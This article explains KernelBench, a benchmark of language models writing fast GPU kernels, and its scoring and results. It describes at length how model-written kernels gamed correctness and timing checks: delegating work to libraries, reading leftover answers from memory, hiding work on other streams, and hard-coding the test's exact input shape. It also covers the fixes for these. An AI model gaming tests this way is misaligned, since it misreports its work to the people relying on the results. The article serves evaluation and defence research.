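# KernelBench: Benchmarking Language Models at Writing Efficient GPU Kernels

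## The task, the scoring and the first results

KernelBench is a benchmark that measures how well language models write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI systems run. The model receives a short piece of machine-learning code and returns a replacement, which has to compute the same result in less time. In *KernelBench* (2025), Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, described 250 such tasks and the scores of seven language models on them. They presented the work in July 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

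KernelBench was motivated by the fact that few people can write efficient GPU code, and those who can need a long time to do it. The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models. FlashAttention, an efficient GPU program for its central operation, appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer. When NVIDIA released a new generation of chips, experts took another two years to adapt FlashAttention to it.

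### Kernels, slow memory and fusion

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor and performs one or a few operations. Most machine-learning researchers never write one. They use PyTorch, a Python library in which a line such as `relu(x @ w)` multiplies two matrices and then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In its default mode, PyTorch eager, the library runs these two operations one at a time with ready-made kernels, many of them closed-source and tuned by NVIDIA's engineers. The multiplication kernel writes its result to the GPU's main memory, and the ReLU kernel then reads all of it back, applies ReLU and writes everything out again.

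That second trip takes time because main memory is large but slow, while the fast memory beside the arithmetic units is small. *KernelBench v0.1*, a post about a later version by the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives a sense of scale. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, which an NVIDIA H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to perform. Moving the three matrices in and out of main memory takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed. ReLU is limited by memory instead, because its arithmetic is trivial but reading and writing the matrix once more takes about 0.02 milliseconds at the same bandwidth.

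Operator fusion means doing several operations in one kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to move to and from slow memory. A fused kernel applies ReLU to each number while it is still in fast memory, which saves roughly an eighth of the total time in this example. The saving is larger when a task combines many operations that each need little computation. GELU, a smoother function similar to ReLU, takes eight separate operations when a programmer writes out its formula in PyTorch, and DeepSeek-V3 made it 2.9 times faster by fusing them.

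A programmer can write a fused kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform and its C-like language, or in Triton, a higher-level language based on Python. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, can also generate fused kernels: it analyzes the whole sequence of operations and merges the ones its rules allow. For a multiplication followed by ReLU and a division, it kept the library's multiplication kernel and merged the other two steps into a second kernel.

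But fusion alone does not make code fast. On that three-step task, the best kernel from the tested language models fused all three steps and still ran at 0.18 times the speed of PyTorch eager. Each of its threads fetched a whole row and a whole column from main memory on its own, which slowed the multiplication and added far more time than fusion saved.

### One task from input to score

Each task is a Python file with a class called `Model`, whose `forward` function holds the PyTorch code to speed up. The file also has a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. In the example Ouyang and colleagues give, `forward` multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The best kernel for matrices this long and thin is not the best one for square matrices. Ouyang and colleagues wanted specialised kernels, so the submitted code doesn't have to work on any other shape.

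The language model has to return a class called `ModelNew` that can replace `Model`. In the basic set-up, the prompt contains one worked example, the addition of two vectors, and suggests fusion and changes of algorithm. The language model chooses which operations to replace and how. The answer is normally a Python file that contains CUDA code as a text string and the instructions that compile it and connect it to PyTorch. For the long, thin product, a typical answer assigns each of the 65,536 output numbers to one thread, which adds up its 131,072 products in a loop.

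If the code compiles, the benchmark runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. A kernel counts as correct only if it passes on all five sets. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the post that announced the benchmark, gives 0.01 as both the absolute and the relative tolerance and describes this as generous. The tasks use 32-bit numbers, and the tolerance was deliberately set to allow kernels that calculate in lower precision.

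Ouyang and colleagues justify using five inputs with a test of 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels passed every time, nineteen gave wrong values every time, and the rest returned the wrong shape, crashed or did not compile. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so more inputs of the same kind would have caught no other faulty kernels. Other kinds of faulty kernel do pass the check, as the next section explains.

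The last step is timing. After three warm-up runs, the benchmark runs each version 100 times with nothing else on the GPU and takes the mean. The speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new kernel's time, so a fall from 2 milliseconds to 1 is a speedup of 2. The best correct kernel that any tested model wrote for the long, thin product had a speedup of 0.16, meaning it took about six times as long as the baseline.

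### The levels

Level 1 has 100 tasks, each with a single operation such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution (the sliding filter used in image-recognition networks) or a loss function. The model has no other operations to fuse with it, and its kernel must often compete with a library kernel that specialists have optimized for years.

The 100 tasks of Level 2 are sequences of three to six operations. A script picked one heavy operation at random, either a matrix multiplication or a convolution, and added two to five lighter ones. A language model then wrote the PyTorch code. The sequences offer opportunities for fusion, but some of them don't appear in any real network.

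Level 3 consists of 50 full architectures, or large blocks of them, from the image classifier AlexNet to a small GPT-style language model. The model being tested must also work out which parts of a long program are worth optimizing. All of these tasks cover only the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, and leave out the backward pass that training requires.

KernelBench also has a fourth level of 20 tasks, built on language models from the Hugging Face software library, but its creators published no scores for it. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a re-evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also left it out. The Level 4 reference code only loads a network from the library, so a language model would first have to search the library's source code to find what it was supposed to speed up.

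### fast_p and other ways of averaging

Each task yields a verdict on correctness and, for correct kernels, a speedup. Ouyang and colleagues combine the two in a measure called fast_p, the share of all tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold *p*:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

*N* is the number of tasks, and the term inside the sum is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With *p* = 0, the formula gives the correctness rate. With *p* = 1, the usual choice, it gives the share of tasks on which the language model beat the baseline.

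In an example with five tasks, three kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.6, 1.1 and 2.3, a fourth computes wrong values, and a fifth does not compile. The fast_0 score is 60% because three of the five kernels are correct. Two of those are also faster than the baseline, so fast_1 is 40%, and only one is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%.

The measure is easy to read, but it throws information away. At *p* = 1 a kernel that is 1% faster counts as much as one that is ten times faster. The obvious alternative is an average speedup, usually a geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. But then someone has to decide what a failed task contributes. Leaving failures out gives

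$$(0.6 \times 1.1 \times 2.3)^{1/3} \approx 1.15.$$

One can also argue that a user would simply keep the original code whenever the new kernel is wrong or slow. Failures and slowdowns then count as 1:

$$(1 \times 1.1 \times 2.3 \times 1 \times 1)^{1/5} \approx 1.20.$$

The second figure is higher, even though it includes the two failures, because it also counts the slow kernel as no slower than the baseline. It can't fall below 1, however bad the kernels are.

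In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues compare nine such formulas, and their data show how much the choice of formula can mislead. On Level 3, Llama 3.1 405B wrote correct kernels for 4% of the tasks (two of 50), and OpenAI's o1 did so for 56%. But Llama scores higher on the geometric mean over correct kernels only, with 0.94 to o1's 0.78.

Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula, baseline and number of attempts. METR takes the best of many attempts at each task and reports the geometric mean speedup, counting failures and slowdowns as 1. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on a language model trained specifically to write kernels, reports a correctness rate and a mean speedup.

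The benchmark version also matters because the makers later enlarged the inputs of many tasks in Levels 1 and 2. Scores vary somewhat even when the version and settings are the same. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a port of the later version in a UK government collection of AI tests, gave GPT-4o a fast_1 of 7%, 6% and 2% on the three levels, while the original code gave 4%, 7% and 4%, so a gap of two or three points between two models means very little.

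### The first scores, in early 2025

Ouyang and colleagues gave each language model one attempt per task and ran the kernels on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU. These models are no longer current, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The table lists each model's correctness rate, then the share of tasks on which its kernel was both correct and faster than PyTorch eager.

| Language model | fast_0, Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | fast_1, Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
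|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 62% | 8% | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 55% | 56% | 56% | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 5% | 30% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 9% | 14% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Even DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, beat the baseline on only 49 of the 250 tasks. It and o1 were the two reasoning models tested, meaning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Their lead was widest on Level 2, where fusion helps. R1's results dropped sharply on Level 3 because it hardly ever produced a working kernel. Among correct kernels in general, the median speedup was below 1 on Levels 1 and 3 and only just above 1 on Level 2.

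Some kernels failed to compile or crashed while running, and others returned wrong values or the wrong shape. The reasoning models failed on fewer than 55% of the tasks and the others on more than 70%. Nearly all of that difference came from compilation errors and crashes, and wrong outputs were about equally common for every model. Ouyang and colleagues suspect a lack of training data, since CUDA makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of code. Their results with Triton fit that explanation. R1's fast_1 fell to 6%, 13% and 2% when it was asked to write Triton instead of CUDA, and many of the errors were specific to Triton.

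The scores also depend on the baseline. Measured against torch.compile, R1 scored 38%, 37% and 2% on Levels 1, 2 and 3. The Level 1 score is higher than against eager because the compiler adds a small fixed overhead to every run, which makes torch.compile slower than eager on tasks that finish in a fraction of a millisecond. The increase therefore does not show that R1's kernels were good.

The choice of GPU also affects the scores. Ouyang and colleagues timed R1's kernels on five other NVIDIA GPUs. With the same code, its fast_1 on Level 2 was 36% on the L40S, 42% on an H100 and 47% on an A10G. Telling the language models which GPU they were writing for did not help much. R1 scored 35% on Level 2 with the H100's specifications in the prompt, compared with 42% without them. It did start to use instructions for the Tensor Cores, the GPU's fast matrix units, in about half of the Level 1 matrix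 multiplications, but most of those attempts failed to compile.

Showing the model examples of well-optimised kernels had a similar effect. When Ouyang and colleagues gave o1 three of them, its code became faster on most matrix multiplications, though still slower than PyTorch's. Its code also became longer and failed more often, and its fast_1 on the benchmark's three levels fell from 10%, 24% and 12% to 6%, 16% and 8%.

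### A thirteen-fold speedup

The largest gain in the first results came on a Level 1 task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix is zero except on the line from its top left corner to its bottom right. The reference code is `torch.diag(A) @ B`, where `A` is a list of the diagonal entries. In the copy of the task on the kernel leaderboard of Sakana AI, a Japanese company, `A` has 4,096 entries and `B` is 4096×4096.

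PyTorch eager executes this line literally. It builds the full diagonal matrix, nearly 17 million numbers of which all but 4,096 are zero, and then performs a full matrix multiplication. This takes about 137 billion operations, almost all of them involving a zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel uses the fact that multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row of the other matrix by one number. Each thread takes one entry of `B`, multiplies it by the diagonal entry for its row and stores the result. This takes about 17 million multiplications and avoids building the diagonal matrix.

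The kernel does several thousand times less arithmetic but runs only 13 times faster, because memory bandwidth now limits its speed. It must still read `B` and write a result of the same size, about 134 megabytes in total, which takes the L40S at least 0.16 milliseconds. The reference took 2.83 milliseconds, so the kernel took a little over 0.2, which is close to that minimum.

This is a real success, and several models found the same trick, which torch.compile had missed. It is less clear how much skill with GPUs this shows, because the kernel is very simple and a programmer who noticed that the matrix was diagonal could get the same saving by changing one line of PyTorch. Part of the gain comes from a wasteful baseline, a weakness discussed later in connection with automated AI research.

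### What ten rounds of feedback added

A human engineer would revise a first draft, so Ouyang and colleagues let three of the models revise their kernels over ten rounds. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten versions was correct and faster than PyTorch eager. After each round, the model received its previous code. In one variant it also received compiler errors, the result of the correctness check and the running time. Another variant provided all of this plus a profile of where the time went.

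| DeepSeek-R1, fast_1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Ten rounds, previous code only | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| With errors and running time | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| With profile as well | 43% | 72% | 18% |

(In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues give 12% as the starting point for Level 3. That was o1's score; R1 started from 2%.)

Ten tries would raise the score somewhat even without feedback, but the second row of the table suggests that most of R1's gain came from error messages and timings. By the tenth round R1 had found a correct kernel for more than 90% of the tasks on Levels 1 and 2. Its kernels for the remaining tasks nearly always failed by computing wrong values, probably because a failed comparison, unlike a compiler error, does not point to a line of code.

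On one convolution task, for example, R1's first kernel took 9.1 milliseconds. Its second did not compile, its third took 1.57 milliseconds, and after two more failures it reached 1.13 milliseconds in the eighth round. This was eight times as fast as its first kernel and slightly faster than torch.compile, which took 1.34 milliseconds. PyTorch eager took only 0.47 milliseconds, so the task still counted as a failure under fast_1.

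Weaker models gained much less from the same feedback. On Level 2, full feedback raised DeepSeek-V3 from 4% to 6%, while ten independent attempts reached 14% and 100 attempts reached 37%. Yet on 34 convolution tasks in Level 1, the model produced no correct kernel in 100 attempts.

These experiments were cheap, and the models were capable of a good deal more than they showed. METR soon got much higher scores from some of the same models by spending more on each task. Later, PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, a system in which AI agents split up a task and search for solutions in parallel, produced kernels that passed the correctness check on all 250 tasks.

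## How faulty kernels pass the checks, and how the checks were repaired

A kernel that passes all five comparisons can still be wrong, and may even do no work at all. Some faulty kernels exploit the check to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Others contain an ordinary bug that a weak test missed. Papers on KernelBench often call both hacking, so readers need to look at the evidence for each finding to tell which one it supports.

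### Code that leaves the work to PyTorch

The easiest way to avoid writing a kernel is to call an existing one. `ModelNew` can contain an ordinary PyTorch operation or a call to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Comparing outputs can't catch this, because the same library code produces both results. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also found answers with real CUDA code that the program never calls, which comparing outputs can't catch either.

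KernelBench's creators therefore began to inspect the code itself. In December 2025 one of them, Simon Guo (simonguozirui on GitHub), proposed *Static Kernel Code Checker* (2025), which searches an answer's text for suspicious patterns. It looks for PyTorch layers such as `nn.Linear`, for code that falls back on PyTorch when the custom kernel fails, and for answers without any CUDA code. The checker became an optional feature of the repository in January 2026. A text search can't determine whether a kernel actually runs or does most of the computation, and Guo left run-time checks of this for later.

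Some library calls are legitimate, however. KernelBench lets the language model choose which operations to replace, and an engineer seeking the fastest program would often keep NVIDIA's matrix multiplication and fuse only the steps around it. Guo accepts this use in the notes and leaves users to decide whether a PyTorch call should disqualify an answer or only trigger a warning. Handing the whole task to PyTorch raises the correctness rate but gains little on fast_1, because the answer runs the same library code as the baseline and takes about as long.

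### Memory that already holds the answer

An empty kernel can pass because PyTorch reuses freed GPU memory. A new kernel usually allocates its output buffer with `torch.empty`, which doesn't clear the memory. If the reference has just run, the buffer may still contain the reference's answer. A kernel that writes nothing then returns the right answer in almost no time. METR removed one far too fast result that it attributed to this effect.

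A kernel that accidentally fails to write its output would pass in the same way, and a search that keeps the fastest passing kernel will select such kernels.

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a search of this kind, the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models write many variants of a kernel and the best ones serve as starting points for more. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a news article on Hackster, the company admitted "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and further exploits in the tasks. It apologised and said it would revise its paper and results.

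Its researchers followed up in September with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first reports a new search on KernelBench's 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, which got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times without the tasks the researchers considered contaminated. Some of the discarded kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting weights, measures time in more than one way and includes backward passes.

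The direct fix for leftover answers is to run the submitted kernel before the reference. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reports that the makers of Kevin did this. KernelBench's repository guide, *Evaluation*, describes a set of kernels deliberately written to cheat, which the benchmark's makers use to test their checks. One of these kernels reuses results from the reference run.

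Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a related failure found in January 2026. A kernel for AMD chips that fused a matrix multiplication, dropout and softmax appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch. It was reading garbage from memory, and it passed until Wafer added a check that repeated runs give the same output. Wafer calls this reward hacking, but reading the wrong memory is also a very common programming error.

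### Work that the timer does not see

A CUDA stream is a queue of work for the GPU, and a program can use several at once. If the timer measures only the default stream and a kernel puts its work on another, the timer may stop while the GPU is still calculating. The output can be correct by the time the benchmark compares it, but the measured time is too short.

METR discarded 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably. Some may have been legitimate, since programmers also use streams to run independent operations at the same time. Making the timer wait for all streams fixes the problem, and KernelBench's test kernels that are written to cheat now include one that moves its work to a second stream.

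There is also a test that works without knowing the trick. A kernel can't finish before the chip has had time to do the necessary arithmetic and move the necessary data, so the larger of these two times is a lower limit. When an H100 multiplies the two 4096×4096 matrices from the previous section, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, so it sets the limit. Each of the 4096² output numbers needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, and in BF16, a 16-bit number format, the chip can do at most 990 trillion such operations per second:

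$$t_{\text{arithmetic}} = \frac{2 \times 4096^3}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.138\ \text{ms}$$

Any measured time below about 0.138 milliseconds is therefore impossible. A time close to the limit is also suspicious, because real kernels never use the chip perfectly.

The test catches only extreme cases. A fake kernel that runs 30% faster than PyTorch may still have a runtime well above the limit. The limit must be calculated from the work the task requires, which can be much less than the work the reference code does. The legitimate diagonal-matrix kernel described earlier would have failed a limit based on the reference's 137 billion operations. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, a paper on live kernel-writing competitions, combines conservative limits of this kind with fixed rules and a language model that reviews the code.

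### Tasks that need no work

A kernel could pass some of the original tasks without using its input. Softmax turns a row of *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so mean(softmax(x)) is always 1/*n*. A kernel that returns this constant is mathematically correct. Other tasks had outputs so close to zero that a kernel could return only zeros and stay within the tolerance of 0.01.

METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, barely changed with new random inputs, or were nearly uniform along one axis. It repaired some others, for example by varying the network's weights so that a stored answer would no longer pass. METR reports that it removed 45 of the 250 tasks, while the post on v0.1 gives the number as 43.

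Dozens of tasks in Levels 1 and 2 were also too short, finishing within microseconds on an H100. Starting a kernel takes a small fixed amount of time, which could hide the difference between a good kernel and a poor one in such short runs. KernelBench v0.1 resized the inputs so that these tasks would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and square matrix multiplication went from 0.347 to 3.81.

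The new version also repaired many of the tasks that METR had flagged. In Level 2, the makers reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax applied to a single averaged number, which always gives 1. In Level 3, they changed recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, so that nothing stayed stored between runs. They replaced tasks only when they saw no way to fix them, as with two in Level 1.

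They deliberately kept some of the redundant operations and drastic averaging that METR had objected to, where real networks use them or where they expose difficult cases. This is defensible because finding unnecessary work is part of optimisation, but a large speedup may therefore reflect some algebra and very little knowledge of GPUs.

Version 0.1 also included a tool that draws test inputs from several random distributions, but it is off by default. This left a gap in the checks that a much stronger model later found.

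### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026 researchers at Meta and Stanford, including KernelBench co-author Azalia Mirhoseini, published *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a re-evaluation with stricter tests and a faster baseline. They gave seven models the standard prompt, took five answers per task and counted the fastest correct one. They ran everything on NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

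They first excluded three Level 2 tasks whose output is always zero. One of these reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 had returned zeros on all three, with speedups of 34x to 235x, and no correctness test could detect this because zero is the right answer.

For the remaining tasks, a kernel had to pass on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Zhang and colleagues left the input shapes unchanged, since writing a kernel for a fixed shape is normal practice in CUDA.

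The multiplication by −1 exposed the most striking exploit, which was in the ReLU task. That task drew all its inputs from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. GPT-5.5's code returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the benchmark's shape, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a proper CUDA kernel for any other shape. This produced an apparent 374-fold speedup.

Checking against the hardware limit would have caught this kernel too. Reading and writing 1.6 billion 32-bit numbers takes an H200 at least 2.7 milliseconds, so a real 374-fold speedup would require PyTorch to take at least a second. PyTorch takes about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100. The kernel is also among the clearest evidence of exploitation in the KernelBench literature, because the code fails only on the test's exact shape and includes a working kernel for all others, which an ordinary bug would not explain.

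Zhang and colleagues also enabled TF32 in the baseline. TF32 is a reduced-precision mode that runs 32-bit matrix operations on the GPU's fast Tensor Cores. KernelBench's baseline leaves it off for matrix multiplication, so a submitted program could appear much faster by calling NVIDIA's library with TF32 enabled. PyTorch users could get the same gain without a new kernel by adding one line of code.

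| Model | Correct | fast_1 | Mean speedup of correct kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61 |

GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 under the old rules to 0.88, and no model's mean reached 1 on any level. These means include kernels slower than PyTorch. A user who kept PyTorch wherever it was faster would still have gained from GPT-5.5's kernels, which were faster on 53% of the tasks.

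Most of the drop in speedup came from changing the baseline. On Level 2, switching on TF32 alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. On Level 1, where many tasks contain no matrix multiplication, the hidden tests lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90. Across all 250 tasks, the baseline change alone affected 21.2%, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. A task counted as affected by the baseline change if at least one model's speedup halved, and by the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel newly failed.

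So most of the inflation was not hacking, and the 11.6% is not all hacking either. For example, GPT-5.5's kernel for a task with group normalisation had an ordinary numerical bug. It computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a textbook shortcut that loses precision when the two terms are large and nearly equal. The kernel failed once the inputs were three times as large.

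Zhang and colleagues also had two language models review the 453 kernels that were still faster than the baseline. Both flagged the same six, and the researchers classed four of these as hacks. At least two of those four classifications are doubtful. Kimi K2.6 matched a list of targets to the rows of a matrix instead of the columns, and the test missed this because the average over a billion random entries came out almost the same. This looks like an indexing mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote a running product that stops as soon as it reaches zero and leaves the remaining outputs at zero. This gives the right answer for all finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero.

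Models with low speedups may still be able to write fast kernels. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation in BF16, where PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached a mean speedup of 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3. They explain that matrix multiplication is faster in BF16, so the memory traffic that fusion saves takes up a larger share of the total time. However, GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of Level 2 tasks in BF16, down from 99%, and the mean excludes the failures.

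All of these results come from single answers, given without feedback, by models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026. They are weak evidence of what newer models can do, or of what the same models could do with repeated attempts and error messages.

### Audits of kernels that had already passed

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, had a language model write additional test cases to check how many accepted kernels were wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, Zhu's team found that KernelBench overestimated correctness on Level 1 by 31%.

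*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reported a higher, much-quoted figure in August: 39.5% of 2,638 accepted kernels were broken at any tolerance, based on a set of twelve tests. The kernels are written in Triton and follow KernelBench's format, but they come from the published training data of *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a system that trains models to write kernels, so the figure is not an error rate for KernelBench's published scores. However, KernelBench's original check would have accepted 93.7% of these kernels, so it misses most of the same faults.

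Most of the 39.5% comes from a single test. Shah and Shrestha put infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) into the inputs, and 868 kernels returned an ordinary number where PyTorch would have passed the NaN or infinity on. Without this test, the share of broken kernels drops to 8.7%. The defect can matter in practice, because a NaN is often how engineers notice that training has gone wrong. But it is an ordinary bug, or arguably an unrequested feature, since hiding these values brings no advantage in KernelBench, whose inputs contain none.

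Shah and Shrestha also checked 213 Level 1 kernels from Sakana AI's archive and found 43 (20.2%) faulty, not counting failures in lower precision. Of these, 37 failed on input shapes other than the original, a failure that KernelBench's rules allow. Only one returned wrong values in the main test with varied inputs.

In *KernelAudit* (November 2026), Li, Song and colleagues compared six checking programs, including KernelBench's, with their own audit of outputs, timing and use of library code. To test whether a kernel relied on a library, they replaced the results of suspicious library calls with random noise and checked whether the final output changed.

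Li and colleagues took their main sample from Sakana AI's archive and from CUDA-L1, another system for generating kernels. Of the kernels that KernelBench's check accepted and the audit could judge, 69.8% failed the audit. The audit found forbidden library use in 67.4% and wrong outputs in only 4.1%. But Li and colleagues added the ban on library use themselves, and they note that the original prompts did not contain a general ban. Human reviewers, who allowed openly declared library calls, estimated the failure rate at 49.7%, with a range of 33% to 53%.

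The audit therefore gives more evidence of unclear rules than of faulty arithmetic. It also found no manipulated timings among 716 kernels, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because it missed the one test kernel in which Li and colleagues had hidden work on a second stream.

### Proof as an alternative to testing

A single tolerance can be too loose for one task and too strict for another, so choosing a better value does not solve the problem. KernelBench later lowered its tolerance for 32-bit numbers to 0.0001, but Martínez and Sorensen, of Microsoft Research, showed that its softmax task still accepts seriously wrong kernels. Each output row has 393,216 entries that add up to 1, so a typical entry is about 0.0000025, far below the tolerance. A kernel that skipped half the entries passed, and so did one that stored every value one place too far to the right.

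The same check rejected a correct kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector. The kernel used the textbook method, but accumulated rounding errors made its result differ from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. Zhang and colleagues had chosen a tolerance of 0.001 because adding many numbers in a different order changes the rounding. With a tolerance of 0.0001, GPT-5.5's correctness on Level 1 would have dropped from 99% to 83%.

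Martínez and Sorensen propose that AI-written kernels should come with a mathematical proof. They use Kuiper, a programming framework in which the author states what a kernel must compute and a computer checks that the code does so. For matrix multiplication, the author states that every output entry equals the sum of products of the matching row and column. The checker also rules out access to the wrong memory and conflicts between threads running at the same time. Only code that passes becomes CUDA. Language-model agents wrote nearly all of the proofs and programs, and the result is a verified kernel for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks. ProofWright, an earlier system that adds proofs to existing CUDA code, had shown that 14% of Level 1 kernels compute the right function.

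A proof covers all inputs that meet its stated conditions, so the softmax kernels above could not have passed. Nor could the ReLU shortcut, which is wrong for negative numbers. But for many tasks the proofs assume exact arithmetic and set no limit on rounding error, so they don't determine how much error to allow. They also don't cover speed, so a benchmark of verified kernels would still need a reliable timer and a fair baseline.

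## Using the benchmark to train models by reinforcement learning

KernelBench's checks matter more when developers use them to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers to a task, a program scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. If a faulty kernel passes the checks, the model learns to write more kernels like it.

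Kernel writing suits reinforcement learning because a computer can do all the grading. Most programming tasks offer only pass or fail, but a kernel's score can keep rising with its speed after the code is correct. The method also needs no expert-written kernels, which helps because public code contains so little CUDA. It needs only PyTorch programs to speed up, and a language model can write thousands of those.

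Training is difficult to start because when every answer to a task scores zero, the model has no better answer to learn from. QwQ-32B, the open model that was trained to make Kevin, found a correct kernel in only 11% of its runs on Kevin's test tasks, even with eight tries per run. KernelBench also has no official split between training and test tasks, so each team has to make its own.

### Kevin

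Researchers at Stanford and the AI company Cognition published *Kevin* in July 2025. They trained their model on 180 KernelBench tasks, 90 each from Levels 1 and 2, and tested it on 100 others, made up of the remaining 20 from those levels and 80 new ones. They built the new tasks the same way as the Level 2 tasks and rejected any sequence of operations already in KernelBench.

Each kernel receives a score based on its speedup over PyTorch eager:

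$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \text{speedup} & \text{if the kernel is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers found the 0.3 bonus for correctness by trial. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored faster ones less. When the researchers gave partial credit for code that compiled, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

An initial version of the Kevin model, which got a single attempt at each task, stopped improving after about 50 training steps. This was partly because a kernel one syntax error away from working scored zero, the same as one that was far from working. Kevin instead gets four turns per run during training, and after each turn it receives the error message or the speedup and tries again.

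A wrong first draft can still lead to a good kernel, so each turn also gets some credit for the turns after it. The next turn's score counts at 0.4 of its value, the one after that at 0.4², and so on. Suppose a run produces a wrong kernel, then a correct one at 0.8 times PyTorch's speed, then one at 1.5 times. The scores are 0, 1.1 and 1.8, and the turns earn

$$\begin{aligned} R_1 &= 0 + 0.4 \times 1.1 + 0.4^2 \times 1.8 = 0.728 \\ R_2 &= 1.1 + 0.4 \times 1.8 = 1.82 \\ R_3 &= 1.8 \end{aligned}$$

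The wrong kernel gets a positive reward, and the slow one gets slightly more than the fast one that followed it. The researchers also tried rewarding each turn with only the largest discounted score among that turn and later ones, which would give 0.44, 1.1 and 1.8 in this example. Summing the discounted scores worked better when the model had eight turns.

The extra turns helped on one test task, which combines a three-dimensional convolution with three light operations. Kevin's first kernel fused them all for a speedup of 1.06. The second did not compile, the third reordered the loops and fell to 0.61, and the fourth got the reordering right and reached 1.19. In the seventh turn, Kevin hard-coded the size of the convolution filter so that the compiler could fully unroll the inner loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93.

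For the final test, each model made 16 runs of eight turns per task, and only the best of these 128 kernels counted. Unsolved tasks count as 0 in the mean speedup below.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup | fast_1 | fast_1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53 | 23% | 10% |
| Single-turn training | 82% | 0.85 | 43% | 16% |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 | 43% | 20% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but the case for training with several turns is weaker. Kevin didn't solve more tasks than the single-turn version or beat PyTorch on more of them. Its advantage was that its best kernels were faster, and a few very fast kernels can greatly raise a mean over 100 tasks. The results also depend on picking the best of many runs. Kevin's speedup averaged over all 16 runs was 0.40.

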